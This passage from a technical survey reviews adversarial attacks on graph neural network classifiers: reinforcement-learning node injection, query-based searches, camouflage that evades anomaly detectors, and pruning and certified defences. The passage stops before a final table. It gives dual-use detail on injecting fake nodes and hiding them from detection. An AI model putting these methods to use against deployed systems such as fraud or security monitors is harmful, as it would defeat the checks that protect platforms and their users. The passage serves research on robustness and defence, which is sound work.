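Zhao and Zhang proposed a similar attack, TEANI (targeted evasion attack via node injection), in *Highly Imperceptible Black-Box Graph Injection Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI 2025). "Targeted" means that the attack aims at a chosen node, and any wrong label counts as a success. Like G2-SNIA, TEANI fixes the edge, adds one feature per action, masks the features already used and trains with PPO on the victim's scores. Zhao and Zhang don't cite G2-SNIA.

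The state is the part of the graph within a few steps of the target, plus any nodes injected earlier and the node being built. A two-layer graph convolutional encoder, learned during training, summarises this neighbourhood. The policy combines the summary with the target's representation and the injected node's current feature list. G2-SNIA's policy, by contrast, receives that list only as part of the neighbourhood average, mixed with the features of genuine neighbours.

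As in G2A2C, the reward is the rise in the victim's loss on the target, plus a bonus when the victim misclassifies it, but TEANI gives the reward after every feature. The episode ends at the first success, and a failed attack can raise the loss more than a successful one, as with RL-S2V's loss-based reward. Without the bonus, the agent could therefore get more reward by using up its words on a node that never changes the label. Zhao and Zhang don't report the size of the bonus.

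They also add a similarity penalty to the training loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}=\big(1-\cos(\hat{A}X[v],\,X[v])\big)^2,$$

which compares the target's own features with the weighted sum over its neighbourhood. The penalty is zero when the two point in the same direction, so it favours an injected node that resembles the target. This conflicts with the attack itself, since the words that move a theory paper to another class are often words that theory papers lack. The penalty also reaches the injected node only through the neighbourhood sum, so it has little effect at a target with many genuine neighbours. Zhao and Zhang report neither the penalty's weight nor a run without it, which leaves its cost and its benefit unknown.

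TEANI's word budget is tighter than G2-SNIA's. Zhao and Zhang typically set the number of features to the average in the original graph, but allowed G2A2C to exceed it.

### How much TEANI improved on G2A2C

The table gives misclassification rates in percent for one injected node with one edge. The last column is the share of initially correctly classified nodes that TEANI made the victim misclassify, assuming that nodes it already got wrong stayed wrong.

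| Dataset | Victim | Clean | G-NIA | TDGIA | G2A2C | TEANI | Newly wrong under TEANI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 18.4 | 24.3 | 29.5 | 36.3 | 59.7 | 51% |
| Cora | GAT | 16.1 | 22.1 | 28.3 | 33.4 | 58.0 | 50% |
| Cora | APPNP | 15.0 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 36.4 | 39.5 | 29% |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.7 | 36.5 | 44.2 | 49.4 | 64.2 | 50% |
| Citeseer | GAT | 27.5 | 35.3 | 52.1 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 59% |
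| Citeseer | APPNP | 24.3 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 32% |
| Cora-ML | GCN | 14.1 | 24.2 | 29.1 | 34.8 | 47.6 | 39% |
| Cora-ML | GAT | 16.1 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 | 37.1 | 25% |
| Cora-ML | APPNP | 15.3 | 23.7 | 28.7 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 25% |

TEANI had the highest rate in all nine cases. Its lead over G2A2C was 23.4 points for a GCN on Cora and 24.6 for a GAT, but at most 3.1 points for APPNP on any dataset. Zhao and Zhang present the attack as independent of the victim's architecture. It has the same access to the victim for every architecture, but its lead clearly varies between them, and they don't explain why.

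The size of TEANI's lead is uncertain because the baselines probably come from another paper. On Cora and Citeseer, the TDGIA and G2A2C figures for all three victims match those published by Ju and colleagues to the decimal. The 36.5% given for G-NIA against a GCN on Citeseer seems to come from an attack on a GAT. Ju and colleagues' GCN misclassified 21.1% of Citeseer papers before any attack, and Zhao and Zhang's misclassified 28.7%, so TEANI started with 7.6 points more errors. On Cora the two GCNs' error rates before the attack agree, which makes the 23-point lead there more credible.

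Zhao and Zhang also left out AFGSM and GB-FGSM, the two attacks that came closest to G2-SNIA. A surrogate attack that picks the best words in order might have closed much of the gap on a GCN, as it did in Chen and colleagues' tests. On Citeseer with a GCN, G2-SNIA reached 81.45% and TEANI 64.2%, even though G2-SNIA had the harder task of forcing one particular label. However, G2-SNIA also had a larger word budget and a cleaned version of the graph.

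TEANI needs few words for some targets. In two examples that Zhao and Zhang plotted, the victim model changed its prediction after five words in one and a single word in the other. On Cora, the first ten words raised the GCN's misclassification rate by more than 20 points, to above 40%, and the next 40 words raised it by roughly 30 more, to around 70%. With five injected nodes per target, the GCN misclassified more than 90% of the targets.

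Later work has not tested G2-SNIA and TEANI against each other. *Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists G2-SNIA among earlier attacks but leaves it out of its experiments. Its attack, which uses a surrogate and one edge per injected node, worked less well on graphs with many edges per node. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* returns to generating all features at once and compares its attack with G2A2C, but not with G2-SNIA or TEANI.

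### Queries to the victim

Neither paper reports how many queries its attack needed. Zhao and Zhang give no figure, and Chen and colleagues estimate the amount of exploration for only one case, the GCN on Citeseer. G2-SNIA overtook the best surrogate attack there after about 21 episodes for each pair of target and label, a count Chen and colleagues call minimal compared with the number of possible word sets.

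The number of queries is much larger. By the reported figures, training had run for 1,600 rounds of 4,096 actions by then, or about 6.6 million actions. Computing the reward for each action requires the victim's scores on a new graph, so this comes to about 6,600 queries per target, or 1,100 for each pair of target and label. Training also continued after that point, because the stopping rule waits for 20 evaluations without improvement, which at the same settings would add another 33 million actions.

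After training, G2-SNIA builds a node without scores, using only the victim's predicted labels on the clean graph to describe each class. TEANI's policy doesn't need scores either, but the attacker has to check the predicted label after each word to know when to stop.

Whether 6.6 million queries is a lot depends on the number of targets. A greedy attacker without gradients could query the victim about every unused word at every step. With Citeseer's 3,703 words and a budget of 54, that takes about 199,000 queries for one target and one label, and 1.2 billion for all 6,000 pairs of target and label. G2-SNIA needed less than a hundredth of that to overtake the surrogate attacks. But an attacker interested in only one pair would need far fewer queries for the greedy search than for training a policy on all the other pairs.

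## Query-based attacks that learn no policy (2021 to 2025)

An attacker who can query the victim model can search from scratch for each target, trying changes and keeping the ones that help, instead of training a policy. Two such searches, the random search that Wan and colleagues ran on small graphs and the bandit attack of Wang, Li and Zhou, have already done well compared with RL-S2V. Others use the same labels or scores as the reinforcement-learning attacks, so comparing the two is a fair test of what a trained policy adds.

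### Working backwards from a wrong label

An attacker who sees only labels can start from a graph that the classifier already gets wrong and undo as many of the changes as possible while keeping the prediction wrong. A simple search from the original graph may have no signal to follow, because a single flip often leaves the label unchanged. In the five-paper toy graph, for example, no first flip changes the label of paper 1.

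Suppose the attacker flips all ten pairs at once. Paper 1 loses neighbours 2 and 3 and gains 4 and 5, so its total is $1-1-1=-1$ and the label changes. The attacker then restores the pairs one by one in numerical order, and takes back any restoration that brings the correct label back. Restoring 1–2 raises the total to 0, so that edge stays deleted. Restoring 1–3 and 1–4 leaves the label wrong, so both go back to normal. Restoring 1–5 would raise the total to 0 again, so the added edge stays. The other six pairs don't involve paper 1. The attacker ends up with two flips, deleting 1–2 and adding 1–5, after 11 queries. The greedy search with scores needed up to 19. (A less lucky order leaves three flips and needs a second pass.)

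Mu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, use this idea against whole-graph classifiers. "Hard label" means label-only access. Their attack gives each pair of nodes a number between 0 and 1 and flips the pair if the number is at least 0.5. The list of these numbers, $\Theta$, defines a direction away from the clean graph. The attacker moves along it until the label changes, and finds the distance $g(\Theta)$ to that point by binary search. The goal is to minimise

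$$p(\Theta)=\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{clip}\Big(g(\Theta)\,\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\lVert\Theta\rVert_2}-0.5,\ 0,\ 1\Big),$$

a continuous stand-in for the number of flipped pairs. Distance alone would be a poor goal. With two pairs and a boundary at distance 0.71, a direction that ends at (0.61, 0.35) flips one pair, while one that ends at (0.5, 0.5) flips both.

To improve $\Theta$, the attacker needs to know whether a small random change of direction lowers $p$. The attacker can test this with one query instead of a full binary search, by querying the victim at the point along the new direction where $p$ would equal its old value. If the label there is wrong, the new direction is better. The attacker averages 100 such answers to estimate a gradient, then uses it to update $\Theta$. On IMDB, a set of social graphs, this method cut the average from 12,943 queries per graph to 1,800, with the same success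 rate.

The attack also needs a good starting point. Mu and colleagues divide the graph into clusters of closely linked nodes. They flip random pairs inside one cluster, then between two clusters, and only then anywhere in the graph, and keep the smallest change that alters the label.

They tested the attack on IMDB, COIL (graphs from computer vision, with 100 classes) and NCI1 (small molecules). The victim was a graph isomorphism network (GIN), and the targets were test graphs it had classified correctly. Each pair of figures gives the result for the starting search alone, then for the full attack.

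| Dataset | Average nodes and edges | Success rate | Edges changed | Queries per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL | 22 and 54 | 89% / 92% | 8.9 / 4.3 | 175 / 1,622 |
| IMDB | 20 and 97 | 79% / 82% | 17.3 / 16.2 | 293 / 1,800 |
| NCI1 | 30 and 32 | 88% / 89% | 12.6 / 7.2 | 437 / 1,822 |

Nearly all of the success comes from the starting search, which is random flipping within sensible regions. The gradient steps use most of the queries and mainly shrink the changes, by about half on COIL and hardly at all on IMDB.

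These budgets are far from tight. Mu and colleagues describe the 20% limit as a share of the graph's edges, but their formula divides by the number of node pairs. An average NCI1 molecule has about 430 pairs and 32 edges, so the attacker may flip about 86 pairs. The average successful attack flipped seven, which is still a lot for a molecule of that size and may well change its true class.

Mu and colleagues compared their attack with RL-S2V using the same number of changed edges and nearly the same number of queries. On IMDB, with a 15% budget, their attack succeeded on 72% of the graphs and RL-S2V on less than 40%. Their attack took 109 seconds and RL-S2V took 7,291. For NCI1, the paper's introduction reports success rates of 92% for their attack and 75% for RL-S2V at a 10% budget, but the 92% can't be right if the same attack reached only 89% at twice the budget.

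RL-S2V was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Changing 16 edges takes 32 choices in a row, and its policy had already struggled with three edges. The test also didn't measure its ability to attack graphs it has never queried. But for an attacker with labels and one graph to attack, the search is clearly the better choice.

The same method could be used for node injection if the attacker added a few unconnected nodes and flipped edges only in pairs that include one of them. Mu and colleagues preferred to edit edges, because node injection can't delete existing edges and its effect depends heavily on where the new nodes are attached.

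### Cluster Attack flips one word at a time

With score access, the search becomes very simple. *Cluster Attack* adds fake nodes after training and gives each target exactly one edge, to one of them. Several targets can share a fake node, so the attacker has to decide which ones. The attack has three stages:

1. For each target, the attacker connects a fake node with random features to it, goes through the words in random order, and flips each word if that lowers the attack loss. Each attempt takes one query. The result is the list of words to which this target is most vulnerable.
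2. The attacker groups targets with similar lists by K-means clustering and assigns one fake node to each group.
3. Each fake node starts with the average list of its group, and the attacker refines it with another round of flips.

A full round takes one query per word, or 1,433 on Cora. With ten targets and four fake nodes, the total is $14\times1{,}433=20{,}062$ queries. The attacker needs to see only the targets, their neighbours and the fake nodes, much less than most surrogate attacks assume.

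With four fake nodes, the attack on Cora succeeded on 99% of targets when there were three, 84% when there were seven and 72% when there were ten. On Citeseer the rates were 100%, 80% and 70%. Having to share fake nodes clearly lowers the success rate. With three targets, each can have its own fake node, so this case is a form of single-node injection with one edge.

The 99% is not comparable with the 36.3% that G2A2C reached on Cora. *Cluster Attack* limits nodes and edges but not words, so a fake paper can contain far more words than any real one. It was compared with Nettack and other attacks that learn no policy, but not with any reinforcement-learning attack.

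For continuous features, the attacker instead estimates a gradient from the model's outputs alone, a form of zeroth-order optimisation. It adds random noise to the fake node's features, checks how much the loss changes, and moves the features in the direction that lowered it. With 12 targets, the attack succeeded on 67% of them in ogbn-arxiv, a large citation graph, after 56,000 queries, and on 15% in Reddit after 21,000. TDGIA, which makes no queries, reached 45% and 9%. The Reddit result comes from the full graph, whereas G-NIA's near-perfect score came from a sparse sample, so the doubts about whether that score would carry over look justified.

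*Derivative-free optimization adversarial attacks for graph convolutional networks* (2021) describes writing the planned changes as a vector and passing it to standard optimisers that need only the victim's loss. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* cites GZOO, a 2025 node injection attack by Yu and colleagues based on zeroth-order optimisation, but doesn't include it in its experiments, which leaves open how a learned policy compares with the most similar kind of search.

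### QUGIA starts from a copy of the target

In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and Zuo (2025) ran a reinforcement-learning attack alongside their own method, QUGIA. QUGIA uses scores and tries to lower accuracy over a whole test set. It connects each injected node to a target and to some of the target's neighbours that are also in the test set, so that one fake node can cause several mistakes.

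The fake node starts as a copy of the target, which keeps it similar to the nodes around it. The attacker may then change only $K$ of its features, moving each to the opposite end of its range (for a word, from absent to present or the reverse). In each round, the attacker keeps some of the current $K$ features, draws replacements for the rest, and queries the victim, adopting the new set only if the loss falls. The share of replacements shrinks over time, so the search moves from wide exploration to small adjustments.

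QUGIA also tracks which features have mattered and samples those more often, using a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a set of probabilities. The printed update rule credits a feature when adding it failed to lower the loss, which is probably a misprint.

The table gives the average result on three undefended victims (GCN, GAT and APPNP) when the injected nodes equal 5% of the graph. Lower values mean a stronger attack. TDGIA and AGIA use the gradients of a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim.

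| Dataset | TDGIA | AGIA | G2A2C | QUGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.899 | 0.920 | 0.953 | 0.815 |
| Citeseer | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.965 | 0.835 |
| Pubmed | 0.950 | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.820 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.900 | 0.881 | 0.903 | 0.778 |

Liu and colleagues call these figures accuracies, but they are more likely the shares of originally correct predictions that stayed correct, because a GCN classifies only about 81% of Cora papers correctly before any attack. If so, QUGIA turned 18.5% of the correct predictions on Cora into errors, and G2A2C turned 4.7%.

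G2A2C came last on all four datasets, behind even the surrogate attacks. Liu and colleagues gave it the same maximum number of queries per node as QUGIA, which puts G2A2C at a disadvantage because it has to learn from its queries before it can attack well. They don't say how large the limit was. They also point out that G2A2C attacks one target at a time and can't spread its budget over many, while QUGIA's wiring lets it do so. So G2A2C is a poor choice for this task, but the result is weak evidence about which method finds better features for a single node.

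### How many targets make a policy worthwhile

A search pays for every target. A policy pays during training and then little or nothing. If the search takes $c$ queries per target, training takes $T$ queries, and the finished policy takes $q$ per target, the policy becomes cheaper once the number of targets exceeds

$$n^*=\frac{T}{c-q}.$$

The table shows this calculation for four cases, with $q$ set to zero. It assumes that both methods succeed equally often and that the policy works on targets it hasn't trained on.

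| Task | Search, queries per target | Policy, training queries | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one edge, Cora | 16 (try every edge) | 100,000 (RL-S2V, assuming one per training step) | 6,250 targets |
| Choose a new node's words, Cora | 2,866 (two rounds of flips) | 101,000 (G2A2C, assuming 100 passes over 1,000 targets) | 35 targets |
| Force a chosen label, Citeseer | 7,406 (two rounds of flips) | 6.6 million (G2-SNIA) | 885 targets |
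| Force a chosen label, Citeseer | 199,000 (greedy, 54 words) | 6.6 million (G2-SNIA) | 33 targets |

The first row is the clearest case. Cora has only 2,708 papers, so training a policy to delete one edge there always takes more effort than it saves. A typical paper has 16 edges, and well-connected papers have more.

Choosing features is different because there are thousands of words and each round of the search has to try many of them. The G2A2C row assumes 100 training passes, which is a guess. With 1,000 passes, the break-even point would be about 350 targets. The G2-SNIA rows include training queries only up to the point where G2-SNIA overtook the surrogate attacks. Including the rest would raise the break-even points to roughly 5,300 and 200.

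*Cluster Attack* also performed well with 40% of its usual queries, which would multiply the break-even points in the second and third rows by 2.5. However, those rounds of flips have no word limit. Under a limit of 54 words, the fairer comparison for G2-SNIA is the greedy search in the last row, against which the policy breaks even after a few dozen targets.

The most important assumption is that the policy works on new targets. RL-S2V's policy was much less effective on unseen nodes, and the published results for G2-SNIA and G2A2C don't cover such nodes. If a policy has to train on each target before attacking it, the training is another form of per-target search. G2-SNIA's training takes about 1,100 queries for each pair of target and label, which is still fewer than either search in the table needs.

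An attack can make these savings without reinforcement learning. G-NIA, the generator from *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, also reuses one attack strategy across targets, but it learns from gradients. A policy trained on rewards lets an attacker do the same with scores and no gradients. An attacker with a good surrogate can avoid queries altogether. In one 2026 comparison on Cora, PGD, a gradient attack probably run through a surrogate, beat G2A2C by 48.0% to 33.1%.

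## Detecting and resisting the attacks (2018 to 2026)

An attacker limited to one node and one edge can do damage only through the new node's features, which can look very odd. Such an attack may be easy to notice, depending on what the graph's owner checks. Researchers nevertheless usually justify tight budgets by arguing that small changes are hard to notice.

### Dropped edges and whole-graph statistics

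Dai and colleagues tested a defence that requires little computation. At every training step they deleted random edges from the graph, so that the GCN learned not to rely on any single edge. They call this adversarial training, although it involves no attack. Each cell gives the GCN's accuracy before and after RL-S2V deletes one edge per target.

| Dataset | Normal training | Training with dropped edges |
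|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 71.60% → 62.70% | 71.30% → 63.90% |
| Cora | 81.00% → 71.20% | 81.70% → 72.80% |
| Pubmed | 79.90% → 72.80% | 79.50% → 72.90% |
| Finance | 88.67% → 85.43% | 88.55% → 85.80% |

On Cora, accuracy under attack rose by 1.6 points, but clean accuracy rose by 0.7, so the defence reduced the damage by only 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 papers. Two training runs of the same GCN could easily differ by that much. But the damage shrank on all four datasets, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the defence probably has a small real effect.

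Sun and colleagues asked instead whether NIPA leaves visible traces. They computed five statistics of the poisoned graphs, shown here for Cora-ML.

| Statistic | Clean | 1% fake nodes | 10% fake nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.397 | 0.404 | 0.463 |
| Characteristic path length | 6.31 | 6.06 | 6.14 |
| Distribution entropy | 0.956 | 0.955 | 0.926 |
| Power-law exponent | 1.885 | 1.868 | 1.840 |
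| Triangles | 1,558 | 1,566 | 1,612 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally edges are spread over the nodes. It is 0 if every node has the same number of edges and approaches 1 if a few nodes have nearly all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the poisoned graphs closely resemble the clean ones, but larger injections are more noticeable.

They also write that NIPA places its edges to form triangles. That doesn't fit Cora-ML, where a 10% injection adds about 1,600 edges, a fifth of the original number, but only 54 triangles. The Pubmed figures look unreliable. With 5% fake nodes, three of the five statistics match the clean graph to four decimals, although the number of triangles rises by 13%.

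Even accurate statistics of this kind reveal little about a single node. Adding one node with one edge to Cora changes the average degree from 4.010 to 4.009, whatever the new node's features. None of the five statistics uses node features, so NIPA's fake papers pass the test despite their noisy features. A network owner looking for fake accounts would check whether each account looks unusual compared with its neighbours.

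### Injected nodes don't resemble their neighbours

Citation graphs have strong homophily, meaning that linked nodes tend to have similar features and the same class. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that injection attacks get much of their power from breaking this pattern, and that a defender can exploit it.

Chen, Yang and colleagues start by comparing injection with edge editing. If one attacker adds an edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, a second attacker can instead connect a new node $w$ to both and choose its features so that the effect on $u$'s prediction is the same. The second attacker can then adjust $w$'s features further to do more damage. They prove that, against a GCN without ReLUs, the best injection attack does at least as much damage as the best editing attack with an equal or larger budget.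 The comparison slightly favours injection, because it counts $w$ as one unit of budget although $w$ adds two edges.

The extra damage has a side effect. They prove that, as the attacker optimises $w$ by gradient descent, the cosine similarity between $w$ and its target never rises and usually falls. To measure the result, they define the homophily of a node $u$ as

$$h_u=\cos(r_u,X_u),\qquad r_u=\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(u)}\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}X_j,$$

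where $X_u$ holds the node's features, $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d$ is the number of edges. So $h_u$ compares a node with the weighted sum of its neighbours, using nearly the same weights as a GCN.

Suppose a target has features $(1,0)$ and two neighbours, each with features $(0.8,0.6)$ and four edges. Its homophily is 0.80. If an attacker attaches a node with features $(-1,0)$ and no other edges, the new node gets a weight of 0.577, the same as the two genuine neighbours combined, and the target's homophily falls to −0.32. If the target had 48 such neighbours, its homophily would fall only to 0.78, so the attack is most visible at targets with few neighbours, where it also works best. The injected node is conspicuous in both cases because its only neighbour is the target, which gives it a homophily of −1.

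#### Pruning edges between dissimilar nodes

A defender can therefore remove edges between nodes that look too different. The GNNGuard defence works this way, reducing the weight of suspicious edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that if a defender deletes every edge whose nodes are less similar than those of the least similar genuine edge, injecting nodes does no more harm than editing the existing graph.

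The proof makes the strong assumptions that every node's features encode its class perfectly and that the attack starts from an edge-editing attack in the way described above. The defence also suits continuous features better than binary word features. The cosine similarity of two lists of 0s and 1s is never negative, so on Cora the most suspicious value is zero, which only means that two papers share no words. An injected paper needs to share only one word with its target to have a positive similarity.

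#### An attack that keeps some similarity

Chen, Yang and colleagues then add a term to the attacker's objective that rewards similarity. They call the result HAO, for harmonious adversarial objective. The attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_w,$$

where $V_{\text{atk}}$ contains the injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets the price of looking unusual. If an injected node has one edge, $h_w$ is simply its cosine similarity to the target. They chose a penalty over a fixed limit because a limit would have ruled out every injected edge.

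The tests covered 38 defended and undefended models. The attacker used a surrogate GCN and made no queries. The table gives the accuracy of the most robust model, first among those that prune or down-weight edges between dissimilar nodes, then among those that combine several defences, such as normalising each layer's output and training on deliberately disturbed features. The last column gives the accuracy of a network that ignores the edges, so injected nodes cannot affect it.

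| Dataset | No attack | TDGIA | TDGIA with HAO | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.74 / 87.29 | 83.44 / 85.72 | 56.95 / 79.45 | 61.75 |
| Citeseer | 74.85 / 75.87 | 74.76 / 75.26 | 60.91 / 72.51 | 65.55 |
| Computers | 93.17 / 93.32 | 88.32 / 91.40 | 74.77 / 90.42 | 84.14 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.77 / 71.40 | 64.49 / 70.97 | 49.36 / 63.57 | 52.49 |

Pruning nearly neutralised TDGIA on Cora and Citeseer. With HAO, TDGIA cut the accuracy of the best pruning defence on Cora by 29 points, to below that of the network that ignores citations. The combined defences lost much less, 8 points on Cora and 3 on Computers.

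As $\lambda$ grows in HAO, the attack gets stronger against pruning but weaker against an undefended GCN. TEANI's similarity penalty applies a related idea inside a reinforcement-learning attack, but its effect is unknown. G2A2C only limits how many words or how much feature change the new node gets, which doesn't make the node resemble its target.

### Anomaly detectors and camouflage

A pruning defence weakens suspicious edges, whereas an anomaly detector finds and removes suspicious nodes. In *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022) tested five standard detectors, none trained on examples of attacks, against their own earlier generator, G-NIA. On the ogbn-products sample, the detectors found 98% of G-NIA's nodes, and 91% when HAO was applied. Without detection, G-NIA made the victim model misclassify about 99% of its targets. Removing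 the suspicious nodes reduced that rate to about 20%, no higher than without any attack.

All of G-NIA's features lay between −20 and 20, inside the genuine range of −75 to 153. A check of the value range, which TDGIA's features were designed to pass, would therefore have missed the injected nodes.

CANA trains the attack against a second network, as in a generative adversarial network. This discriminator receives the two-hop neighbourhoods of injected and genuine nodes and learns to tell them apart. The attack is trained to fool both the victim model and the discriminator, and an additional loss keeps the injected nodes from all looking alike. HAO, by contrast, assumes that linked nodes are similar, which isn't true of every graph.

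The next table gives misclassification rates in percent, averaged over the five detectors and two defended models, GNNGuard and FLAG (which trains on perturbed features).

| Dataset | No attack | G-NIA | G-NIA with HAO | G-NIA with CANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-products | 23.83 | 25.51 | 25.03 | 50.92 |
| Reddit | 10.25 | 11.67 | 9.67 | 43.06 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 30.82 | 32.51 | 34.06 | 35.43 |

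With CANA, G-NIA raised the misclassification rate by about 27 percentage points on ogbn-products, 33 on Reddit and 5 on ogbn-arxiv. On ogbn-products, that is a little over a third of its effect without detectors or defences.

Each form of camouflage works best against the kind of check it was designed to evade. For a basic gradient attack on Reddit, adding HAO raised the misclassification rate against GNNGuard from 24.79% to 52.22%, while adding CANA raised it to only 34.78%. Against isolation forest, a detector, CANA reached 43.28% and HAO only 12.54%, barely above the 11.44% of the undisguised attack. An owner who uses both kinds of check is harder to fool than either result alone suggests.

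These tests use many fake nodes, one for every target, with up to 3 edges each on ogbn-products. A single fake node is harder to find at the same detection rates because false alarms can far outnumber it. In a graph of 10,494 products, a detector that flags 98% of fake nodes and wrongly flags 2% of genuine ones would flag about 210 genuine nodes along with the one fake. The owner could shorten the list by checking only recently added nodes, which is easy on a platform that records when accounts were created.

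### JANUS adds camouflage to reinforcement learning

*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) builds camouflage into an actor-critic attack much like G2A2C and uses the same kind of reward, based on the victim's scores. Two further terms push the injected node to look genuine.

The first term compares the injected node's features with those of well-connected nodes near the target, using optimal transport, which measures the cost of turning one distribution into another. In the printed formula, a single injected node can assign its whole weight to the closest reference node, so the cost is the squared distance to that node. The second term comes, as in CANA, from a discriminator that compares genuine graph structure with the attacker's. The generator also receives a random code that the discriminator has to recover from the finished graph. This is meant to make the attacker learn recurring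 patterns in the graph.

Injecting one node with one edge against an undefended GCN, JANUS reached a misclassification rate of 60.7% on Cora and 66.9% on Citeseer, compared with 39.1% and 50.3% for G2A2C. JANUS also led on the other six datasets. In a separate test on Citeseer, the attacker injected 1,000 nodes with two edges each.

| Attack | FLAG | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 43.7% | 45.8% |
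| TDGIA with CANA | 44.0% | 48.9% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 47.9% | 49.6% |
| JANUS | 50.5% | 60.4% |

Zhang and colleagues left G2A2C out of this test. They also don't give the defended models' error rates on the clean graph, so the table ranks the attacks without showing how much damage each did.

They also tried to detect the injected nodes on ogbn-products with isolation forest. They report an AUC (the probability that the detector rates a random injected node as more suspicious than a random genuine one) of 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO and 0.48 for JANUS, which is no better than chance. This is a strong result, but it covers only one detector on one dataset.

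Removing the camouflage terms made JANUS weaker even against the undefended GCN. The misclassification rate it caused on Citeseer fell from 66.9% to 43.2%, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth directly improves the attack. This conclusion contradicts the trade-off that Chen, Yang and colleagues found with HAO, and it can't be true of the best possible attack, because an attacker without constraints can still choose the same nodes. The constraints more likely made training easier by steering the search towards useful features. Without them, JANUS also did worse than G2A2C, which reached 50.3%, and this suggests that it trained poorly.

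### Few reinforcement-learning attacks have met a defence

Of the seven reinforcement-learning attacks published from 2018 to 2025, RL-S2V and JANUS were tested against defended victim models. RL-S2V was tested only against random edge dropping, and JANUS against GNNGuard and FLAG. The main experiments on the other five (NIPA, ReWatt, G2A2C, G2-SNIA and TEANI) used ordinary classifiers.

The large comparison by Chen, Yang and colleagues includes neither RL-S2V nor NIPA, so the published success rates of most of these attacks were measured without any checks for an attack. An attacker who can query the victim model could in principle train directly against the defended version, since the reward would then reflect the defence. JANUS is the best evidence that this can work, but it also relies on camouflage.

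### Guarantees against any injected node

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against the next one. Certified defences instead guarantee that no attack within a stated budget can change a prediction. The usual method is randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, gave the first such guarantee for general node classification against injected nodes. The attacker may add up to $\rho$ nodes with any features and up to $\tau$ edges each. In every random copy, the owner deletes each edge with probability $p_e$ and cuts all the edges of each node with probability $p_n$. If a copy happens to lose all of the attacker's edges, the injected nodes can't influence anyone. The probability of this is at least

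$$\tilde p=\big(p_n+(1-p_n)(p_e+p_n-p_ep_n)^{\tau}\big)^{\rho}.$$

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the vote shares of the top two classes on the clean graph. In the worst case, every copy that keeps an attacker's edge votes for the runner-up. The top class then has at least $\tilde p\,p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up at most $\tilde p\,p_B+(1-\tilde p)$, so the prediction is safe if

$$\tilde p\,(p_A-p_B+1)>1.$$

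For ten injected nodes with five edges each and $p_e=p_n=0.9$, $\tilde p$ is 0.95, and a lead of five percentage points is enough. Deleting only edges, with probability 0.9, would give $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$, far below the minimum of one half, which is why an older method that does this certified nothing at this budget.

The next table shows the share of test papers that the vote classified correctly and with a guarantee, when each injected node has at most five edges. Each entry uses its own best smoothing settings, so a single classifier may not achieve every value in a row.

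| Dataset and attack | No attack | 3 nodes | 5 nodes | 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, evasion | 73.5% | 73.0% | 73.0% | 72.9% |
| Citeseer, evasion | 67.4% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Cora-ML, poisoning | 81.9% | 66.6% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| Citeseer, poisoning | 71.7% | 53.0% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

An undefended GCN classified 81.6% of Cora-ML papers and 70.0% of Citeseer papers correctly, so the evasion guarantee lowers accuracy by about 8 and 3 points. The poisoning figures also hold only if the attacker adds no more edges to a node than the node already had. To obtain them, the owner has to train a new model on each random copy, and these experiments used 1,000 copies.

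A guarantee for three nodes with five edges also covers one node with one edge, so at least 73.0% of the Cora-ML papers are safe from every attack that injects one node with one edge, known or not. TEANI left a GCN with 52.4% accuracy on Cora-ML, and G2A2C left it with 65.2%. The data splits differ, but under this budget the certified classifier's guaranteed accuracy is clearly higher than the GCN's accuracy under attack.

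However, the certified classifier barely uses the graph. With $p_e=p_n=0.9$, an edge survives only if the owner deletes neither it nor either endpoint. This has a probability of 0.001, so each copy keeps about eight of Cora-ML's 8,416 edges. Most votes therefore depend on a paper's own words, and a network that ignores edges is already immune to nodes injected after training. Lai and colleagues recognise this and report only settings whose clean accuracy beats that of such a network.

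Lighter smoothing keeps more of the graph but loses the robustness guarantee. With $p_e=0.1$ and $p_n=0.7$, certified accuracy on Cora-ML was zero, but when a HAO attack injected 50 nodes, the smoothed model's accuracy fell only from 81.4% to 80.8%, while a plain GCN's fell from 81.6% to 76.4%.

#### Many nodes at once

The formula treats each target as if the attacker could spend the whole budget on it. In *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024) calculate an upper limit on how many targets an attacker could flip when one graph has to serve for all of them. In a two-layer network, an injected node affects only targets within two steps, so the attacker has to divide the budget among the targets. The calculation uses a linear program that takes about a minute.

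On Cora-ML, with up to six edges per injected node and $p_e=p_n=0.9$, the two methods guaranteed the following shares of 100 correctly classified targets.

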